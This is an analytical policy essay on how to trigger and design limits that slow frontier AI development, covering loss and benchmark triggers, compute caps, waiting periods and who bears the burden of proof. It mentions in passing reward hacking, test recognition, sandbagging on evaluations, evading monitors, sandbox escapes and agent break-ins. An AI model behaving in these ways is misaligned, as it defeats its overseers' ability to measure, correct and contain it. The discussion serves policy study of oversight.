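There may not be much time to decide. Two days later the evaluation nonprofit METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months, early in 2027. At the old rate, it would take nearly a year and a half.

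Which rate is the better guide depends on why the curve bent. On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the steep part of the curve is a backlog of research clearing, which has little to do with AI speeding up research, and that the curve should therefore flatten. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model that ended this period, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not insist that this explanation is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis. The earlier data fit it well, since OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is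 an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

How much the cause of faster progress matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to slow AI whenever it improves too quickly for society to adjust, a backlog that clears in a few months is as valid a reason to act as any other cause. But for a rule meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, firing in the spring of 2026 may have been a false alarm.

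Comparing labs is harder than tracking one lab. According to Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026), Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, and that alone lowers their perplexity per token. In the example above, the model gave the whole four-token phrase a probability of 1/128. If another model gave the phrase the same probability but split it into seven tokens, the average would be 7/7 instead of 7/4 and the perplexity 2 instead of 3.4, although it predicted the text no better. A common limit on unadjusted perplexity would therefore stop Anthropic first. Several OpenAI researchers replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right. One can give every model the same text and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

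### What perplexity misses

Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses since 2023. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The table uses figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post. The last column gives Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared within each company.

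| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

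Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on the index while their loss barely moved. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. This is a very good argument against relying on loss alone, and there's no obvious way around it, because the gap comes from the nature of loss and more careful measurement wouldn't close it. The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. METR found that OpenAI's loss accelerated sharply in 2026 without an equally large acceleration in the capability index.

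Kaplan also thinks loss would be easy to manipulate. A lab could change how it ends pretraining, add other goals to the training, or use training data in a different format from the test. Each would make the loss look worse without harming the finished model. No customer buys a model for its pretraining loss, so a lab loses practically nothing by reporting a worse one. To look worse on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while hardly hurting the capabilities a lab cares about. Davidmanheim answered that perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, unless a lab deliberately sabotages its score on a known text. An outside evaluator can prevent that sabotage by picking the text. The changes to training that Kaplan describes are harder to police,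 because a lab might have honest reasons for each of them.

His remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push labs toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase points. As evidence that stronger pretraining helps, he cited an automated audit of four models with similar later training. The score for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But these are four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize a test, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the tests. Kaplan acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary.

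Pachocki has the opposite worry. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they check. Neither has shown which effect is larger.

Pachocki and Kaplan are closer than their exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", while Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how far humans remain involved. Neither has proposed a numerical limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If he is right, any first numerical limit would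 be little better than a guess.

### A benchmark index, and a worked rule

Epoch AI, which does not build frontier models, computes the Epoch Capabilities Index. Unlike loss, the index reflects gains from reinforcement learning. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It rose by about 15 points a year between September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini led with 136.4, and November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0.

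Suppose a law takes effect if the best score rises by more than 20 points in a year. Assume the ordinary pace is 14 points a year, the dangerous pace is 28, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. That standard error is probably cautious, since Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4. The rule compares two scores, so if their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points.

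At the ordinary pace, the true rise is 14 points, and the rule gives a false alarm if chance adds more than 6. Six points is 1.41 standard errors, so under a normal distribution this happens about 8% of the time. At the dangerous pace, the true rise is 28 points, and the rule misses the doubling only if chance subtracts 8 or more. Eight points is 1.89 standard errors, so the rule detects the doubling about 97% of the time.

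That looks like a good alarm for one year, but if the pace stays the same for five years, the chance of at least one false alarm grows to about one in three. Delay is a bigger problem. If the pace doubles just after a reading, the agency finds out a year later, when the best model has gained 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro a year and a half later. If the pace doubles halfway between readings, the true rise for that year is 21 points, barely over the line, and the rule misses it about 41% of the time. When that happens, the limit does not start until eighteen months after the change, by which time the best score is 42 points higher. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a disastrous swarm of agents might be six to twelve months away, and on that timetable a rule that takes a year to detect faster progress may be useless.

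The agency could look more often and lower the threshold in proportion. The error does not shrink along with the interval, though, so the alarm gets worse:

| Time between readings | Rise that triggers the rule | False alarm at the ordinary pace | Doubled pace caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 points | 8% | 97% |
| 6 months | 10 points | 24% | 83% |
| 3 months | 5 points | 36% | 68% |

With quarterly readings, most ordinary years would bring at least one false alarm. Whether that is acceptable depends on the response an alarm triggers. A two-week wait while experts investigate would be reasonable in exchange for nine months' warning, but a long shutdown on the same evidence would be hard to defend.

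Fitting a line to every model released during the year, instead of using only the first and last readings, reduces the error in the yearly rise from 4.2 to about 2.7 points if there are thirteen monthly readings. But somebody then has to decide which models to include. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which had a trend of 29 points a year, several times with different models included. One version fitted the data quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Under the rule above, a single jump and a lasting change of pace could look the same for a year, though only the change of pace is a reason for a lasting limit.

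It is also unclear whose progress should count. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores each roughly doubled their rate of improvement once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The industry's best score did not speed up twice. He asks why Anthropic's later speedup should be attributed to AI helping with research, when it might be the same advance in reinforcement learning reaching a second company. Tracking each lab separately could penalize one for catching up. Tracking only the industry's best score would avoid this, but a lab accelerating from behind could go unnoticed until it took the lead.

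Public scores lag as well. The unreleased Anthropic model in the earlier table scored 6.9 points higher than the company's best released model, a gap of about half a year's progress at the ordinary pace. An index trigger would therefore have to cover internal models, which means letting an outsider test them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends such testing, with some benchmarks kept private so that labs cannot train for them. It also considers that a lab might train its models to underperform on tests of research ability to avoid stricter limits. Evaluators could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks to see whether hidden skill appears, and by using automated auditors to check the lab's research for signs that it taught models to underperform.

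### Measuring automated research directly

All these measures track the effects of faster research. One could instead measure the suspected cause, which is how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic published a first set of figures and wants outside evaluators to monitor them. In principle, such figures could give the earliest warning of recursive self-improvement, before better research has had time to produce better models.

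Labs have often estimated the speed-up by asking their staff, which is easy but not very reliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Its staff survey had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could sway the answers, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to judge such speed-ups accurately. METR also objected that the report left out the chance of a large acceleration well before full automation.

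The share of work that AI performs becomes harder to use as a trigger as automation nears 100%, though it seems more objective. Under Amdahl's law, automating 90% of the work can speed it up at most tenfold, but the limit rises to twentyfold at 95% and a hundredfold at 99%. An error of a few percentage points hardly matters at 50%, but near 100% it can be the difference between fast and explosive progress. No one can measure a share of "research" that finely. Lines of code are easy to count but, as Anthropic concedes, overstate the gain. A lab could also stay under a limit by keeping a person formally in charge of each step to approve whatever the model suggests.

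The best attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let the evaluators see internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain about how to combine it. A regulator could demand the same access and keep the details confidential. But companies, legislators and the public would then have to accept a limit without seeing the evidence for it, and the people who had seen the evidence might disagree about what it meant.

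The link from automation to faster progress is uncertain. IFP, a Washington think tank, found in its report on the July statement that there is good evidence that labs are automating more of their research but only limited evidence that this has sped up AI as a whole. Anthropic's benchmarks showed a new, steeper trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Forecasts also differ. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing over 99% of the tasks by 2032. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports Pachocki's warning that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. This uncertainty is a decent argument for some kind of conditional rule, since lawmakers would not have to pick a date.

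### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Frontier developers already have their own triggers. In their safety frameworks, they list dangerous abilities, such as conducting cyberattacks, and state what they will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the model has reached that level.

At least one of these triggers has been met. According to the software company Vellum, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. In response, OpenAI rolled the model out slowly and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a special access program. So a company can declare that its own product has met a trigger, even at a commercial cost. But a slow rollout, like release testing, doesn't necessarily slow research inside the lab.

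Capability thresholds are more directly tied to the dangers people fear than loss or an index is. A model that can break into well-defended networks is worrying whatever its perplexity. But thresholds give late warning, because a lab normally runs the tests on a model that already exists. They also do not measure speed, although one could time how quickly models move from one level to the next. Finally, the test results depend on the model trying its best. As models get better at recognizing tests, a low score becomes weaker evidence that an ability is missing.

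A government could set thresholds specifically for automated research. The AI Futures Project, for example, models limits on labs' use of compute that begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. IFP wants thresholds for the research activities most likely to cause severe harm, and thinks concrete thresholds could help people compromise when they disagree about how much AI research will speed up. Skeptics may accept a threshold they don't expect AI to reach. But people who expect a fast takeoff will want a lower one, because they think it may be too late to act once the speedup is dramatic enough to see.

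### Serious incidents

An incident trigger would impose a limit after a specified kind of failure, such as a model escaping from its test environment or attacking outside computers. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in and the later sandbox escape worked roughly this way, except that the company wrote the rule after the incidents.

Incidents are the most persuasive kind of trigger politically, and the Hugging Face break-in changed more minds about pacing than any benchmark did. People don't have to agree on a scale or a trend to see that agents have broken into another company. Incidents also happen in conditions the developer did not design, so they reveal failures that tests have missed. Their weakness is that they come late. A rule triggered by incidents can prevent a second serious failure if the first is small, but it has failed if the first is a catastrophe. A year without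 known incidents is also poor evidence of safety, since more capable models may be better at hiding what they do.

An incident shows how well a lab controls its models rather than how fast they are improving. A badly configured test environment can lead to a serious escape even when progress is slow. The right response may then be to fix the environment, and slowing every lab in the country would be excessive. Similar incidents at several companies would be better evidence that capabilities have outrun the means of controlling them. There was some evidence of this kind by the autumn of 2026. IFP noted that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less involved.

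The lab is usually the first to know about an incident, and sometimes the only one. If reporting an incident can bring a limit on the company that reports it, a careful lab with good monitoring will find more incidents and face more limits than a careless one. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the limit to all frontier developers and by punishing concealment much more severely than the incident. But a shared limit gives each lab a reason to hope that its rivals will keep quiet too, so the trigger would still depend on embedded evaluators or whistleblowers who can report what the company would rather not.

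## Slowing measures and how much time they buy

Once a trigger puts a limit into effect, how much the limit slows AI development depends on which part of the development cycle it restricts. At a frontier lab, people and AI agents run many small experiments to find better training methods and data. The lab then uses a great deal of compute for a large training run, tests the resulting model, and deploys it both to customers and inside the company, where it helps with the experiments for its successor.

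A lab that loses time at one point in this cycle can usually make up some of it at another, so the stated size of a measure, such as 60 days or 15% of compute, is a poor guide to the delay it causes.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period acts on the last step by keeping a new model out of research on its successors for a set time. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a California bill, describes a version in which the lab could meanwhile keep training the model, test it, sell access to it and run it for safety and security work. The lab's researchers still have the previous model, so their work slows down but doesn't stop.

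An example with invented numbers shows why a 60-day wait then delays the next model by less than 60 days. Suppose that building the next model takes 360 units of research work, and that a lab does 3 units a day with its newest model and 2 with the previous one. Without a wait, the job takes 360/3 = 120 days. With a 60-day wait, the lab does 60 × 2 = 120 units with the old model, and the remaining 240 units take 80 days with the new one. The total is 140 days, so the wait delays the next model by 20 days.

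In general, if the wait ends before the job does, a wait of *w* days delays the job by *w* × (1 − *a*/*b*) days, where *a* is the daily work with the old model and *b* the daily work with the new one. The delay depends heavily on how much better the new model is. If the new model did 20 units a day instead of 3, the job would take 18 days without a wait and 72 with one. A waiting period therefore slows explosive progress much more than slow progress, so it needs a trigger less than other measures do.

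In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a much longer wait, under which labs could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group similarly thought that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself might accept such a rule, since it would have less effect if they are right.

Labs save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so a lab could try to escape a wait by upgrading its research model in steps too small to count as significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), by the LessWrong user annawang, proposes comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. The lab would file a short digital fingerprint of the checkpoint with an auditor and could use that exact version for ordinary internal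 work only after a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.

### Limits on how labs use their compute

A cap on research compute acts earlier in the cycle, on experiments and the training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would define capability research as any use of compute that helps make models more capable, including experiments, making or filtering training data, training, and running models internally to support this work. In its example, a lab spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers. Capping capability research at 20% would raise the customers' share to 51%, so the lab would still earn money from chips it moved away from research.

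A cap on research compute slows progress less than proportionally. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab whose pace of research varies with the square root of its research compute. On that assumption, cutting research from 64% to 15% of a lab's compute reduces the pace by only about half, since the square root of 15/64 is 0.48.

The cap is also a share of a lab's total compute, which grows as the lab adds chips. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, then after a year 15% of the total is as much as 60% was at the start, and the lab has nearly all of its old research compute back. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) avoids this by suggesting a fixed limit, either zero or 10% of what a lab was spending on compute at the end of 2026.

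A government could also slow the growth in the number of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple theoretical model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI's time horizon, a measure of the length of the tasks AI can complete. The result holds only if better algorithms cannot by themselves lead to still better ones at an accelerating rate. But that acceleration is a large part of what supporters of pacing fear, so the result is a poor guide to the cases that worry them most.

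A cap on compute also does not stop researchers from finding ways to get more out of each chip. Labs could also move work outside the limit. The AI Futures Project points out that a lab might pay another company to generate training data for it, or train on records of its customers' use. It proposes that labs agree to do neither.

A minimum share of compute for safety slows development only if the compute comes out of capability research. A lab that had to devote another 5% to safety could take all of it from the compute that serves customers, without slowing its models' improvement. The AI Futures Project therefore pairs a minimum of 25% for safety with a minimum of 70% for customers, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. To estimate the effect, it assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used for capability research, because the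 two kinds of research overlap.

The overlap also makes a safety minimum hard to enforce, since a lab can describe much of its ordinary research as safety work. The group would therefore require labs to publish the code and results of whatever they count toward the minimum. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay for it alone but share the benefits with its competitors. The group acknowledges a drawback: a lab may keep its best production code out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and researchers would then learn less about the models that matter. The group would start the minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if a lab spent it all on capabilities.

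### Ceilings and blocks

A ceiling on the models used for automated research is stricter than a waiting period because it does not lift with time. The government picks a capability level, and no lab may use a model above it for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls this a freeze. Labs could still train and sell stronger models, and researchers could still work with weaker ones.

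Unlike a compute cap, ceilings and long waits keep the most capable models out of AI research, which postpones the point at which an AI could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its own goals. But auditors have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The rule also has to be based on capability instead of size. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms already improve so quickly that a newly trained small model could beat older, larger ones, so exempting small models could undo a wait of several months.

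A block forbids a training run or a release until the lab shows that its safeguards are good enough. A block on release, like ordinary release testing, does not restrict research inside the lab. A block on training also allows some research to continue. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, distinguishes a lab that stops only its frontier training runs from one that also stops small-scale research on capabilities. The first lab can keep discovering better methods and apply them all at once when training resumes. annawang decided against blocking training partly for this reason, and partly because it would encourage labs to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing.

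The AI Futures Project would close most of this gap by requiring labs to use all their compute to serve customers for a while. This would pause frontier development, and the group thinks the government could impose the pause with almost no preparation. People could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and labs might generate training data in advance.

Amodei and OpenAI both want a lab to show adequate safeguards before it passes certain capability thresholds. Westover thinks this is the wrong way to slow down at present, and compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than the driver thinks. Someone could also steal a lab's methods along the way and build the dangerous model that the lab held back. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, so an auditor would largely be guessing, under heavy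 pressure to approve.

These are good reasons not to rely on blocks alone, but weaker reasons to leave them out, since an auditor who insisted on good evidence could stop a model that a compute cap would allow. The AI Futures Project, on whose blog Westover was writing, had viewed a similar measure more favorably in August. It proposed that outside assessors estimate each lab's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the government set a maximum, such as 1% a month. Such a rule would reward a lab for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. The group said this was probably the ideal system, but that it would need more preparation and be difficult to run well.

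### How much delay the forecasts predict

Two days after Amodei's third essay, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect of his proposed wait. The paper used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which simulates AI progress through milestones that include the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025).

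In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each wait delays progress by less than its full length because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. The total delay is longer than 60 days because the wait applies to every new model. Six generations like the one in the example above would lose 120 days in total, though the closeness to 126 is a coincidence.

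Lifland reported results for other milestones, also from the AI Futures Project's modeling. The table lists them alongside Gould and Bostock's figures and Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a cap.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
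| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

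All these figures are model outputs, not observations. The estimates for waits agree fairly well, but this only weakly confirms them because they rest on the same group's forecasting work. Lifland assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement, which he acknowledges is generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. However, Lifland thinks the simulation slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

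The forecasts behind these estimates have shifted a lot. The December 2025 version of the model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A year later, Lifland and his co-authors on the California bill had median forecasts of 2027 for the full automation of AI research, a harder milestone. The estimated delays may be more reliable than the dates, because subtracting one date from another partly cancels their errors. But the delays still depend on how much each new model speeds up research, which even METR's evaluators inside Anthropic found hard to judge.

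Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Their simulation supports this, since a 60-day wait gained 126 days, about a third of a year. That is 2.1 days gained per day of waiting, down from 2.6 for a 14-day wait. If that trend continued, gaining a whole year would take a wait of six months or more. Westover suggests six months, and the AI Futures Project suggested nine.

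The delay from the scheme could still reach a year if officials used their power to lengthen the wait. Gould and Bostock's estimate covers only the wait, and Amodei's capability thresholds might add more time.

A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has its largest effect after AI has taken over most of the research. elifland and romeo therefore think the best policy, leaving politics aside, would combine them. California's bill does, and Lifland and colleagues think it might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". The bill does not yet set the size of the cap or the length of the wait, so this estimate is closer to a hope than a forecast. Larsen and Dean expect at least as much time from a cap alone. The estimates can overlap this way because the time gained depends so heavily on how strict the limits are and whether labs can get around them.

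Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic could no longer stop AI after six more generations of Claude, and that the company makes no progress during each wait. The waits would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He says six generations may be a gross overestimate. Gould and Bostock's simulation, in which research continues during the waits, gives less than half of the 84 days.

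His deeper objection is moral. Anthropic would like every lab to wait 60 to 90 days but will not wait that long unless its competitors do. Häggström holds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. The 14-day wait has some value as practice, since the lab has to learn how to keep a model out of one kind of work while using it for another, but much less as protection if it gains only about five weeks.

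### What the extra time is worth

Much of the safety work that could fill the extra months needs the newest models. annawang notes that more capable models have problems that are harder to find in a short test, such as problems with how swarms of agents behave, how a model acts over a very long task, and how it uses a memory of earlier work. Researchers can look for these problems only once the model exists. Other safety work, such as monitoring AI agents or securing a lab's computers, can begin on today's systems but may need a lot of compute.

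A waiting period suits this work well because the new model already exists, and safety researchers can use it while capability researchers cannot. Under a block on training, everyone has to work with older models. Researchers still have plenty to study, but they cannot check whether a safeguard that works on one generation will also work on the next.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a lab to make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. He believes that public use would help researchers improve alignment and show governments what AI can do. Without such a rule, he expects the leading labs to keep their best models to themselves, because a public release takes a lot of work that doesn't speed up their research. Under his rule, Anthropic would have to release the models it is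 now withholding from the public before using them for capability research.

The obvious objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a lab that cannot trust its safeguards when the public uses a model should trust them even less when the model is building its own successor. This is convincing for loss of control, since a hidden group of misbehaving agents could do the most damage inside the lab, but less convincing for misuse. A lab can screen and monitor a few thousand employees much more easily than millions of strangers, so a model could be unfit for sale because it can provide dangerous information about biological weapons, yet still be reasonably safe in the lab.

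The timing of the extra months also matters. The AI Futures Project thinks they are most valuable late in the period when AI takes over AI research, because the risk is higher by then and the AI systems are good enough to help with safety research and governance. A constant compute cap gains most of its time earlier, when AI systems are less capable. But a government that saves its slowdown for later may never impose it, because its leaders may change their minds or may not agree that the moment has come until it has passed.

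Lifland thinks a year or two would not be enough, because he expects safety to take many years even if AI does some of the research. Larsen and Dean likewise think the year gained by their cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They see it mainly as time for governments to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

Gan's economic model poses a different challenge, because in its main scenario safety effort matters much more than time. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. One kind of danger comes with every month that a capable AI model is in use, and another comes with every gain in capability, however slow. Slowing down increases the first kind and leaves the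 second unchanged, while safety research reduces both.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how slowing down could backfire. If the dangers over the whole period add up to *H*, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Suppose the first kind of danger adds 0.02 a month and the second adds 0.5 in total, however long the progress takes. Over 18 months, *H* is 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86, and the probability is 58%. If the same progress takes 30 months and nobody does useful safety work, *H* rises to 1.1 and the probability to 67%. The extra year reduces the risk only if safety research cuts *H* by more than 22% from that higher level.

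In Gan's main scenario, the probability of a catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then moves compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, which lowers the probability to 51% without changing when new capabilities arrive. If the probability at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better.

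This is a good argument against valuing delay for its own sake, but it depends on how much customers can give up. Gan's main scenario limits their loss to about two months' worth of service. Slowing research becomes more attractive as that limit rises, and also if research already takes most of the compute. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier lab, which spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers. Such a lab loses less by taking the compute from capability research than from customers, and doing so slows development. The probabilities are judgments that Gan put into the model, so they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

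### If computing power piles up

Labs will probably keep buying chips during a slowdown. They could then resume with a large stock of unused computing power and untried ideas, which researchers call an overhang. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, and an overhang is one way to end up in one. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and AI can then catch up most of the way to where it would have been.

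Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the pace of research varies with the square root of compute. On those assumptions, a lab would end a one-year limit with four times as many chips as it had at the start, and would then move through any given stretch of capability about twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. It would reach the dangerous stretch later but spend less time in it, and the AI Futures Project considers the months in that stretch the most valuable.

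The effect differs between measures. Under a cap, the spare chips serve customers, and the lab may be able to move them back to research quickly. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" but warns that some of its infrastructure could prove unsuitable if its needs change. A block on training lets untried methods build up as well. A waiting period leaves the smallest overhang, since research and training continue and the lab holds each new model back for only a few months.

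The AI Futures Project calls the spare compute "dry tinder" and worries about it more under a long international agreement than under a short domestic limit. Labs that expected a cap to last might also buy fewer chips, which would leave less compute spare. The danger comes from a sudden end to the limit, so the government could reduce it by raising the cap gradually. It could raise the cap by a few percentage points a month, for example, and stop if the models began to improve faster than expected.

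## Who reviews a limit and when it is lifted

When a cap is raised step by step, somebody has to decide beforehand whether each step is safe. Suppose that once the best score on a capability index has risen by more than 20 points in a year, a law bars labs from using a new model for AI research until 90 days after they finish it. The score rises by 24 points, and the limit takes effect on January 1. A lab finishes a new model on March 1, so its wait runs until May 30, when a government agency can let the lab use the model, extend the wait or add conditions. On July 1, the agency also has to review the limit itself.

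The May decision is about whether this model is safe enough to help build its successor, while the July decision is about whether the whole industry still needs to slow down. A lab with excellent safeguards could get a favorable decision in May and still have a weak argument in July, because its evidence reveals little about its competitors.

Suppose that by the July decision the best score has risen by only 6 points since January, a pace of 12 points a year. That pace is too slow to trigger the limit, but the limit itself may have caused the slowdown, in which case lifting it would bring the fast pace back. The law therefore needs a separate test for lifting the limit, such as the milestone in monitoring AI that Pachocki wants labs to reach before they cross a perplexity limit. Without such a test, the agency can only loosen the limit a little and see whether the index rises faster.

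### Who has to prove what

In May the agency will probably have evidence pointing both ways, so its decision will depend heavily on which side has to prove its case and to what standard. Suppose officials put the chance of serious harm from the model at 10%. If the lab has to show that the chance is below 1%, it must keep waiting. If the government has to show that harm is more likely than not, the lab can go ahead. The two rules give opposite results for any estimate between 1% and 50%.

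A practical reason to put the burden of proof on the lab is that the lab has the evidence. It will run the tests and hand over the results if it has to persuade the agency, but if it wins whenever the evidence is thin, it does better to find out and disclose as little as possible. However, an agency that demands near certainty can keep a limit in place for years without showing that a model is dangerous.

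Amodei has called for the government to be able to block training and release, but a draft bill that Anthropic showed to a few congressional offices would put a heavy burden of proof on the government. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

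Under Anthropic's draft bill, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of issuing no order. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

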